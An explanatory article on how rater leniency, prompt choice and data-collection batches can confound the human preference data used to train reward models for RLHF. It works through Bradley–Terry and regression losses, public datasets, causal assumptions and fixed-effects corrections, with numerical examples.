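# Confounding by rater, prompt and batch in reward model training data

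## Reward models and the human judgements they are trained on

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The developers collect many such judgements, fit the reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

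Human judgements reflect more than the quality of the responses. A strict rater gives the same answer a lower mark than a generous one does. Some prompts draw worse answers than others, and a company that changes its instructions or interface partway through a project may get different judgements afterwards. These influences do limited harm if they affect all kinds of response evenly. But if the generous raters happen to receive most of the long answers, a model fitted to the pooled data can mistake the raters' generosity for an effect of length and score long answers too highly. Statisticians call this confounding. Collecting more data in the same way averages out random error, such as a slip of the mouse, but does not reduce confounding. Confounding also differs from a real difference in taste between raters, which would remain even if the company divided the work evenly.

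### One judgement, from prompt to training example

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the method to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Their employer, OpenAI, released 64,832 of the human comparisons and included one in full in the documentation, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020).

In one comparison record, the prompt is a post from a legal-advice forum. The poster had been in a crash at a Dutch junction, believed the other driver was speeding, and asked whether anyone could investigate. The record contains two summaries of the post, the first by a language model and the second by the poster. A hired worker read both summaries before seeing the post and noted what each one conveyed, writing "Unclear what happened." for the poster's. After reading the post, the worker still chose the poster's summary, with a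 confidence of 8. The record also includes an identifier for the worker, the label "batch9", and the name of the model that wrote the first summary.

Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already summarise and added a layer that outputs a single number. Their training formula uses the post, the two summaries and the worker's choice. The data file also records the worker's identity, the batch, the source of each summary, the confidence and the notes, but the formula does not use them.

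The researchers sent comparisons to workers in large batches and, between batches, retrained their models on all the data collected so far. The current model wrote some of the summaries, so workers on later batches judged output from different models than workers on earlier batches did. Commercial vendors also deliver data in batches. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes contracts under which a vendor delivers data weekly over, for example, six weeks, with the first weeks used for calibration.

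### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

To get scores out of choices, developers usually rely on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y1 to y2 is then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If y1 scores 1.5 and y2 scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73.

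In training, the choices are known and the scores are not. The developer adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response)).

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose y1 and 1.31 if the rater chose y2. The less expected choice also changes the scores more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected. That is 0.73 if the rater chose y2 and 0.27 if the rater chose y1. Over many comparisons of the same two responses, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share. If 73 raters in 100 choose y1, for example, the two scores end up about 1 apart.

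The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response changes no probability. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one after training by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that the shift can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit.

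The formula also uses a single function r for all raters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write the standard dataset as entries (x, y, y′, ℓ), which contain a prompt, two responses and a label for the winner, but don't identify the rater. When two raters choose differently between the same two responses, the formula treats the disagreement as chance variation around a shared score. Such disagreement is common even among careful people. On a subset of the summary comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another 73% of the time and with their hired labellers 77% of the time. Some of the disagreement is surely due to carelessness or close calls, and some may reflect settled differences in what people want from a summary, but the loss is the same in both cases.

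### Pointwise ratings

A rater can score a single response on a fixed scale instead of comparing two. In Lambert's example, the scale runs from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). A developer can train a reward model on these pointwise ratings by regression, minimising the squared difference between the model's output and the rater's score. With this loss, the best prediction for responses that the model cannot tell apart is their average rating.

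When a reward model is trained on absolute scores, a rater's leniency becomes part of the training target. A 4 from a rater who often gives 5s is weaker praise than a 4 from one who rarely does, but the loss treats the two scores the same. In a pairwise comparison, the same rater judges both responses, so a habit of adding half a point to every score doesn't affect which one they choose. However, the choice alone doesn't show whether both responses were excellent or both were poor, or how much better the chosen one was.

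Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared ratings with pairwise preferences on identical prompts and responses. Annotators first rated each response on several five-point scales, then said which of the two was better and by how much. The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the stated preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But the annotators' combined preferences still favoured one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so the five-point scale was too coarse to capture differences that people could see.

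Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons performed about equally well. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 tasks in which the model picks the better of two responses, a regression model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7. A combination of both methods reached 94.1. These scores give little reason to prefer one format, but concern about lenient and severe raters is a separate reason to prefer comparisons.

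### What collectors record and what training discards

Besides the text and the judgement, a data collector can record who the rater was, who wrote the prompt, which batch the judgement belonged to, which model generated each response, and what the interface looked like, including which response came first on the screen.

In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have produced the second response more often, or that people may favour whatever they read last. An analyst who knew which model wrote each response could test these explanations by checking whether the gap persists when the same model wrote both.

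The standard loss doesn't account for the rater or the batch, so Lambert's sample code for a reward model takes in only the prompt and its chosen and rejected responses. This information is often lost before training starts. For example, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge each pair, kept the three judgements closest to one another, and averaged them into one label, which therefore doesn't represent any particular person's opinion. They dropped a pair if those three judgements were still far apart or if the average was zero.

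Public datasets often omit rater identifiers. HelpSteer2 has none, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used each annotation's position in the file as a stand-in, and warns that this does not recover the true identities. MultiPref does identify its annotators, and also records other details of each judgement, including the strength of the preference and the time the annotator spent (*ResponseRank*, 2025).

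Two further public datasets with rater identifiers are useful for studying confounding. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, surveyed their backgrounds and values, and had them talk with language models on topics of their choosing. Participants saw up to four responses to their opening prompt, each from a different model, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses at every later turn. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to the participant's survey answers. Kirk and colleagues accept that such scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

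Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built the Community Alignment dataset with annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who picked the best of four responses. They instructed the model to write responses that reflect diverse values, because ordinary sampling tends to produce four responses with similar outlooks. Many annotators also judged the same prompts, so researchers can directly measure how much people differ over identical text.

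| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Form of judgement | Score from 1 to 100 for each response | Choice of the best of four |
| Comparisons (one per set of responses) | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Author of the prompt | The rater | Researchers for some opening prompts, otherwise the rater |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

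PRISM and Community Alignment both convert easily into pairs for Bradley–Terry training. A choice of one response from four gives three pairs, so Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, obtained about 137,000 pairs from 45,800 choices in a subset of Community Alignment. Their reward models took only text as input, although PRISM offers 77 fields of information about each user.

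### Two raters and a reversed preference

Discarding the record of who gave each rating can mislead, as an invented example shows. Two people rate answers on a numerical scale. Both prefer short answers to long ones by exactly half a point, and they differ only in leniency, with one scoring every answer two points higher than the other would. They receive different mixtures of short and long answers.

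| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 80 answers, each scored 5.0 | 20 answers, each scored 5.5 |
| Harsh rater | 20 answers, each scored 3.0 | 80 answers, each scored 3.5 |

An analyst who ignores the raters and averages each column finds

long: (80 × 5.0 + 20 × 3.0) / 100 = 4.6

short: (20 × 5.5 + 80 × 3.5) / 100 = 3.9.

Long answers appear better by 0.7 points, although neither rater prefers them. The true effect of length is −0.5, so the error is 1.2 points. It arises because the lenient rater, who scores 2.0 points higher than the other, supplied 80% of the scores for long answers and 20% of those for short ones. That gap of 60 percentage points, multiplied by the difference in leniency, gives the error (0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2). If each rater had scored 50 answers of each kind, the averages would have been 4.0 for long answers and 4.5 for short ones, which matches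 the true effect. The distortion requires both a difference in leniency and an uneven split of long and short answers between the raters, and it disappears when the analyst compares long with short answers separately for each rater.

If a reward model were trained by regression on these 200 ratings and could use only the length of each answer, it would learn to predict 4.6 for long answers and 3.9 for short ones. Training a chatbot against this model would then produce longer answers, even though both raters prefer shorter ones. Two million ratings divided in the same proportions would give the same two averages.

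Prompts can end up unevenly divided among raters without anyone planning it. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM participants of different backgrounds brought up different subjects. Older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Whenever raters write their own prompts, rater and prompt will tend to be correlated, and some features of the responses will be correlated with both.

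Pairwise data would have avoided this error if each rater had compared a long answer with a short one, because both would have chosen the short one every time. Pairs built from the pooled ratings would not avoid it. Suppose a developer draws a long and a short answer at random and labels the one with the higher score as the winner. The long answer wins only when its score came from the lenient rater and the short answer's came from the harsh one (5.0 against 3.5), which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of draws. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those pairs would score long answers higher by log(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.58.

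## What makes a rater, prompt or batch effect a confounder

In the example above, leniency distorted the apparent effect of length only because the lenient rater received most of the long answers. A definition of confounding therefore has to cover both how raters judge and which responses they receive. It also has to refer to judgements that nobody made, such as the scores the harsh rater would have given to the long answers that went to the lenient rater.

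### Potential outcomes

Statisticians call such judgements potential outcomes, whether or not anyone made them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply this idea to preference data by treating a prompt and two responses, (x, y, y′), like a treatment in a medical trial. Each person has a potential label L(x; y, y′) for each treatment, equal to 1 if they would prefer y and 0 if they would prefer y′. The dataset contains a person's labels only for the few pairs they judged, but the reward model has to predict the average potential label for any pair, including pairs nobody has seen.

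The choices in the data reveal that average under three assumptions:

- Consistency: the label a person records for a pair is their potential label for that pair. A bug that sometimes swapped the two answers on the screen without logging it would break this.
- Unconfoundedness: the prompt and responses a person receives are independent of that person's potential labels.
- Overlap, also known as positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of coming up.

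Confounding occurs when the unconfoundedness assumption fails, as it does in the two-rater example. If a company assigned prompts and responses to raters at random, the assumption would hold no matter how much the raters differed.

### When users write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar see the main danger in data from users who write a prompt and then judge the answers to it. They write C for whatever it is about a user that affects both steps. In their example, C is medical expertise. Experts ask about niche topics, which draw answers full of jargon, and experts also like detailed answers more than other people do. Drawn as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, the problem looks like this:

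prompt and responses ← expertise → preference.

Such a route, which starts with an arrow into the treatment and ends at the outcome, is a back-door path. It produces an association between technical answers and favourable judgements even if jargon has no effect on the judgements. Holding expertise fixed blocks the path. The developer then estimates the average label separately for experts and for everyone else, and needs unconfoundedness and overlap to hold within each group.

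Whether a variable is a confounder depends more on causal paths than on the associations they produce. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, reject an older definition that counted any variable associated with both treatment and outcome, because adjusting for some such variables introduces bias. They propose that a confounder is a variable, fixed before the treatment, that belongs to a minimal set of variables whose adjustment removes the confounding, meaning that no smaller part of the set would be enough. A rater's expertise can meet this definition, but the confidence a rater reports after reading both answers cannot, because the answers affect it.

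Whether the medical expert's preferences cause an error depends on what the developer wants to know. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to prefer technical answers to specialist questions. If only experts ask those questions, it should learn this. The preference becomes an error when a patient pastes in a line from a scan report, or when the model also favors jargon on ordinary health questions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests recruiting PhD students in fields such as chemistry and collecting their conversations about their own research. Such data would show what chemists want from answers about chemistry, but not what other people would want from them.

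Usage logs have the same structure when people choose which language model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates its summaries highly. Differences in average ratings between models then partly reflect differences between their users. Assigning models at random breaks the link between users' tastes and the models they use, but it annoys users, so such experiments stay small. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomised experiment is enough to recover how good each model is on average, provided each model can be rerun on stored prompts. The large log isn't needed for the estimate to be valid, but it can make the estimate more precise. Their proof covers single-round exchanges in which the model's output depends only on its recorded input.

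Prompts can confound such comparisons even when users don't differ. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) describes a system that sends harder questions to a larger model. The larger model's average score may be lower simply because its questions were harder. Recording each question's difficulty and comparing the models on questions of similar difficulty would solve this.

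### Overlap when every text is different

Taken literally, overlap is impossible for text because most pairs of responses occur only once in a dataset and are judged by one person. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a weaker requirement. They assume that a limited set of features, such as topic, tone and correctness, determines how much people like a response, and they require every combination of those features to occur. Some combinations are rare in practice. For example, answers to work questions are seldom informal, and complete answers are seldom short.

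To measure the damage, they ran an experiment without raters. They took responses that already had scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions, and computed each preference by a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then selected sets of 15,000 training pairs, varying how strongly the two qualities were correlated. On new pairs with the same correlation as the training set, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8% over the same range.

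Only such conflicting pairs show how much weight each quality should get. If the differences in the two qualities follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, conflicting pairs make up a share 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π of the data. That is half the pairs at a correlation of zero, but only about 14% at 0.9. This experiment had no confounding, so poor overlap does harm by itself. Confounding tends to make overlap worse, because users who share an objective write the same kind of prompt.

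### Noise, taste and context

Raters can disagree, or give labels that a developer would call wrong, for reasons that have nothing to do with confounding. The remedies differ.

| | Would random assignment remove it? | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Yes | No |
| Random label noise | No | Yes |
| Real differences in taste | No | No, but it makes them easier to measure |
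| Legitimate effect of context | No | Yes, the model can learn it |

Random noise weakens a preference without reversing it. If every label has the same chance ε of flipping, with ε below one half, and a share p of the correct labels favours a response, then the share in the data is ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With ε = 0.2, a preference of 80% shrinks to 68%, which is still a majority. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with the right ranking is enough to improve a chatbot, even if the gaps between its scores are wrong. The paper also treats an annotator who always picks GPT-4's answer over an older model's as a kind of noise. But such an annotator mislabels every pair in which the older model's answer is better, and the proof requires error rates below one half. These errors also all favour GPT-4's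 style, which a reward model can learn.

Experiments with artificial noise mostly support the theory. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses at random and found no loss of performance until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, was more fragile. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the margin in a small model, and swapping 33% halved it in a larger one. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about preferences, yet the correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. A reward model's preference for long answers therefore doesn't prove confounding, because random noise can also produce it.

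Errors can also be systematic without being confounded. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers shifts in judgement that push in one direction, concentrate on certain prompts and affect many raters who work under the same conditions. A reward model is likely to learn these shifts. If every response were equally likely to be judged by raters in that state, there would be no confounding, but the labels would still be biased. Randomly assigning raters to responses would not correct this bias, but better working conditions might.

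The word "confounder" often has a looser meaning in work on reward models. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, call response length a confounding factor because their reward model gave longer answers higher scores. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise draws a causal graph without raters, in which features such as length and style distort the model's scores. But if raters choose an answer because it is long, length caused the choice. The developer may not want this effect, but no third variable links length to the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that unconfoundedness concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain.

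Raters also differ in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators often disagree about how long an answer should be, although as a group they lean towards longer ones. If 60% of people like long answers and 40% like short ones, a random sample will show a 60% preference for length. That average is accurate, but it is a poor guide for serving the 40%. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of two people with opposite tastes who both end up with lukewarm coffee. It calls the annotator's identity a confounding factor, but identity has no effect on which options either person compares, so in the causal sense this is a mixture of tastes rather than confounding.

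Averaging different tastes can still give misleading results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. This includes unobserved confounders and tastes unrelated to the prompt. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

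In one example, 60% of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response b has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and response c has a value of 2 for everyone. Response a has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But b beats c 90% of the time, which gives b a higher Borda count than a, so the model scores b above a. The pairs were random, so there was no confounding to remove. However, if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the model's ranking matches the ranking by average value.

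An analyst needs several judgements from the same person to tell taste from noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) takes annotators who rated at least five prompts on one harmful theme and compares the variance of those ratings with the variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 suggests a settled view about that theme. A ratio near 1 suggests the person has no particular view, or none that the ratings show.

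The prompt can change which response people prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing. The prompt then affects both the length of the responses and the preference for length, as a confounder would, but the reward model receives the prompt as input and should learn how the preference depends on it. Removing every influence of the prompt would also remove this useful information.

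### A batch whose responses really are better

Anthropic collected its public helpfulness data in three tranches. The responses in one came from its base models. In another, an early preference model had chosen most of the responses as the best of 16. The responses in the third came from models sampled while the company repeatedly updated its training. Suppose raters in a similar project score single responses, and the average rises from 3.2 in an early batch to 3.8 in a later one.

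If each response would have received the same score in either batch, the later batch's higher average reflects better responses, and the batch is not a confounder. The batch then affects scores only by changing which responses people judge. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument, provided that nothing else connects it to the judgements. Forcing the two batches to have the same average would discard good evidence about what makes the later responses better.

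Adjusting for an instrument can also increase the bias from a confounder that remains uncontrolled. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, shows that in a linear model with standardised variables, the adjustment multiplies the remaining bias by 1/(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between the instrument and the feature of interest. With c = 0.8, the bias becomes about 2.8 times as large. Suppose that response length varies partly with the batch, which is harmless, and partly with the unrecorded tastes of the people asking. Comparing only within batches removes the harmless variation, so tastes account for a larger share of the remaining variation in length. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) extends the result to many, but not all, non-linear models.

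Real batches are rarely pure instruments. The later batch may have new instructions as well as better responses, in which case it also affects the judgements directly. In Pearl's linear model, adjustment still reduces the total bias if this direct effect is large enough compared with the batch's effect on the responses. The company can't tell from the averages of 3.2 and 3.8 which effect raised the scores, but it could have the later raters score some of the early responses under the new instructions. If those scores stay near 3.2, the later responses are better.

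### Two groups of raters and two empty cells

Sometimes a dataset contains no comparison that could separate rater effects from prompt effects. Suppose one group of raters sees only coding prompts and another sees only chat prompts, and each rater compares a longer answer with a shorter one. The table gives the share who prefer the longer answer.

| | Coding prompts | Chat prompts |
|---|---|---|
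| Group 1 | 80% | no data |
| Group 2 | no data | 40% |

People in general may want longer answers about code and shorter ones in chat. Both groups would then choose the longer answer 80% of the time for coding and 40% of the time for chat. Or the prompt may make no difference, and group 1 may just like long answers. Group 1 would then choose the longer answer 80% of the time for both coding and chat, and group 2 would choose it 40% of the time for both. Both accounts fit the two filled cells perfectly, as do many accounts in between.

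No statistical method can distinguish the two accounts, because both predict exactly the same data. More ratings in the filled cells, a larger reward model or a record of each rater's group would not change this. An analyst can choose between the accounts by assuming, for example, that the groups have identical tastes, but then the conclusion comes from the assumption.

Whether the difference comes from the prompts or the groups matters once the chatbot has users. Suppose half of the users resemble group 1, half resemble group 2, and both halves ask both kinds of question. If the difference comes from the prompts, 40% of users want the longer answer in chat. If it comes from the groups, (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60% do. A reward model trained on the filled cells would score shorter chat answers higher in either case, even though most users in the second case want the longer ones.

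Data in one more cell would help separate the two effects. If group 2 also judged coding prompts and chose the longer answer 60% of the time, its increase from 40% in chat would be due to the prompts, and the gap between its 60% and group 1's 80% in coding would be due to the groups. To predict group 1's choices in chat, the analyst would still have to assume that the change in prompts shifts both groups' preferences equally. If the shift is equal on the log-odds scale that the Bradley–Terry model uses, the prediction is 64%. With data in all four cells, the analyst could check that assumption.

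### The HH-RLHF experiment

Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset has two empty cells of this kind. In one part, people mostly made ordinary requests and raters chose the more helpful response. In the other, people mostly tried to provoke harmful behaviour and raters chose the less harmful response. Nobody judged responses to ordinary requests for harmlessness, or responses to provocative prompts for helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that models trained on both parts could detect the type of prompt and apply the standard that went with it. To break the link between prompt type and standard, they had GPT-3.5 judge responses by the opposite standard.

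Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the enlarged dataset to vary the strength of the confounding. Their parameter ρ is the probability that the rater's objective matches the type of prompt. The two are unrelated at ρ = 0.5 and always match at ρ = 1.0, as in the original data. For each of six values of ρ, they trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons, split equally between the objectives, and tested them on held-out comparisons. All the models received the rater's objective and fixed numerical representations of the text from Llama-3-8B, an open language model.

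The base model is a single network that takes the text and the objective as input. The multihead model first turns the text into a shared internal representation, then passes it to one of two scoring layers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The adversarial model adds another network that predicts the objective from the shared representation, and the rest of the model is trained to make that prediction fail. Because objective and prompt type are correlated in confounded data, this pushes the model to discard information about prompt type while keeping the information needed to predict the choices.

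The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. Guessing would score 50.

| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
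| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

With no overlap, at ρ = 1.0, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched examples, and the adversarial model did worst. It scored 68.4% on matched examples, so a developer who tested only on data like the training set would have missed the problem. Once a tenth of the training examples were mismatched, the adversarial model rose to 58.9% on mismatched examples, and with a fifth it reached 61.3%. The rise to 61.3% was about three quarters of its total gain from removing the confounding altogether. The base model improved much less over the same range, from 54.9% to 56.7%. The adversarial model therefore needed some overlap, though only a little, to outperform the base model.

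Confounding explains only part of the gap between matched and mismatched examples. At ρ = 0.5 there is no confounding, yet the adversarial model still scored 2.6 points lower on the mismatched examples. This may be because the mismatched labels are synthetic. When Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge by the same standard as the original raters, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. Lowering ρ also put more of GPT-3.5's labels into the training data, so the models may have improved partly by learning its labeling patterns.

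Unlike ordinary reward models, these models also had information about which objective lay behind each judgement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a standard reward model without that information, on comparisons where the objective was unrelated to the type of prompt. This removes the confounding but leaves two conflicting standards in the data. On 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, the model scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness judgements and 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness.

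## How fixed effects and matched comparisons remove shared influences

In the example of the lenient and the harsh rater, an analyst could recover the true effect of length by comparing each rater's scores for long and short answers. A fixed-effects model makes such comparisons at once within thousands of strata, which are groups of judgements that share a rater, a prompt or a batch, and combines the results. Each stratum has a constant, called its fixed effect, that accounts for whatever raises or lowers all its scores equally.

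Economists developed the method for data on farms and workers. *Panel Data* (Chamberlain, 1984) repeats an earlier example in which farmers on good soil hire more labour because they know it will pay off. Comparing different farms then overstates the effect of labour, because part of the larger harvest comes from the soil. The soil stays the same from year to year, so comparing one farm's harvests in different years removes its influence. A rater's leniency can distort the estimated effect of answer length in the same way when lenient raters receive most of the long answers.

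### Subtracting each stratum's average

Write y_si for the score of response i in stratum s, and x_si for a feature of that response, such as its length. The model is

y_si = β x_si + α_s + ε_si,

where β is the effect of the feature, α_s is the stratum's constant and ε_si is random error. Averaging over the stratum gives ȳ_s = β x̄_s + α_s + ε̄_s. Subtracting this from the first equation gives

y_si − ȳ_s = β (x_si − x̄_s) + (ε_si − ε̄_s).

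The constant has dropped out. The analyst doesn't need to know its value or assume anything about how it relates to the feature. Least squares then gives

estimate of β = Σ (x_si − x̄_s)(y_si − ȳ_s) / Σ (x_si − x̄_s)²,

with both sums running over all responses in all strata. This is the within estimator. Chamberlain points out that an ordinary regression with a separate indicator variable for each stratum, often called a dummy, gives exactly the same estimate.

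In the two-rater example, let x be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The lenient rater's scores average 5.1, and the harsh rater's average 3.4.

| | Answers | Score minus rater's average | Length minus rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater, long | 80 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lenient rater, short | 20 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Harsh rater, long | 20 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Harsh rater, short | 80 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

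Over the 200 answers, the products of the last two columns sum to −16 and the squares of the last column sum to 32. The estimate is −16/32 = −0.5, which equals the true effect.

Adding fixed effects can change an estimate substantially in real data. Chamberlain estimated how much more young American men earned when collective bargaining set their wages. The estimate fell by 40% when the model included a separate constant for each man, probably because lasting differences between the men accounted for much of the apparent premium.

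### Centring the scores but not the features

A developer might do only half the procedure, subtracting each rater's average from the scores and then training a reward model on the adjusted scores as usual. In the example, the adjusted scores of long answers average (80 × −0.1 + 20 × −0.4) / 100 = −0.16, and those of short answers average 0.16. The estimated effect of length is therefore −0.32 points, while the true effect is −0.5.

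The shortfall arises because a rater's average also depends on the quality of the answers that rater received. The two raters differ in leniency by 2.0 points, but their averages differ by only 1.7. The lenient rater's share of long answers was 60 percentage points higher, and each long answer loses half a point, so the gap between the averages shrinks by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. Subtracting each rater's average therefore leaves 0.3 points of the leniency difference in the scores. Because the lenient rater scored more of the long answers, this creates an error of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 points in the estimated effect of length.

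With one feature, centring the scores but not the feature gives an estimate equal to the true effect multiplied by the share of the feature's variance that lies within strata. Here that share is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. If one rater had received only long answers and the other only short ones, the share and the estimate would both be zero. An analyst might then conclude that length doesn't matter. The within estimator would give zero divided by zero, which shows that the data contain no suitable comparison.

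Centring the scores but not the features can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect when there are several features. Suppose that length and formatting vary independently within each rater's work, with a variance of 1, while the raters' averages for the two features rise and fall together, also with a variance of 1. If the true effects are 1 for length and 0.1 for formatting, the estimates will be 0.63 for length and −0.27 for formatting.

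Gormley and Matsa, in *Implementing Fixed Effects Estimation*, criticise the same shortcut in finance, where researchers often subtracted the industry average from the outcome but left the explanatory variables unadjusted. They recommend fixed effects because more data typically does not remove the shortcut's error.

### What a constant can absorb

The derivation assumes that a stratum adds the same constant to every judgement in it. Suppose instead that the lenient rater added two points to long answers and nothing to short ones. That rater would score long answers 1.5 points higher than short ones, while the harsh rater would still score them 0.5 lower. The within estimator would return the average, 0.5, which describes neither rater. For the same reason, a single constant cannot correct for a rater who uses only the middle of the scale or who grows stricter over several months.

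Chamberlain's version also requires the random error in each score to be unrelated to the features of every response in the stratum, including later ones. Some ways of collecting data break this condition. In PRISM, the model that received the highest opening score continued the conversation. A participant who overrated a wordy response by chance would then have seen more text from the same model, so the error in the first score would be correlated with the length of later responses. Subtracting the participant's average would not remove that correlation.

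A stratum's constant also absorbs real effects that don't vary within the stratum. With one constant per prompt, an analyst can't tell whether answers to coding questions are better than answers to medical ones. This matters little to a chatbot developer who only wants to rank answers to the same prompt.

An analysis of ratings may need one constant for each rater and another for each prompt. Gormley and Matsa note that subtracting averages usually removes only one set of constants, so the analyst must estimate the other directly. They recommend software that handles two large sets of constants, because a standard program needed nearly 40 gigabytes of memory for one dataset of American companies.

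### From accept-or-reject labels to Bradley–Terry

Some interfaces ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each response. Subtracting averages no longer works, because the constant now acts inside the function σ:

P(rater accepts response i) = σ(r_i + α_s).

The statistician Georg Rasch used a model of this form for educational tests in 1960, where r_i was a candidate's ability and α_s was the easiness of a test. Here the response replaces the candidate, and the rater and prompt together replace the test.

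Suppose a rater judges two responses to one prompt, and the two judgements are independent once r_1, r_2 and α_s are fixed. Then

P(accepts only response 1) = e^(r_1 + α_s) / D

P(accepts only response 2) = e^(r_2 + α_s) / D,

where D = (1 + e^(r_1 + α_s))(1 + e^(r_2 + α_s)). Now keep only the cases in which the rater accepted exactly one of the two. Within these cases, the probability that it was response 1 is

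e^(r_1 + α_s) / (e^(r_1 + α_s) + e^(r_2 + α_s)) = σ(r_1 − r_2).

The factor e^(α_s) appears in every term and cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits this derivation to a 1978 paper by Andrich. Econometricians call the resulting method conditional logit. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2025), in *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects*, trace it from Rasch's work on tests to a 1980 paper by Chamberlain that brought it into economics.

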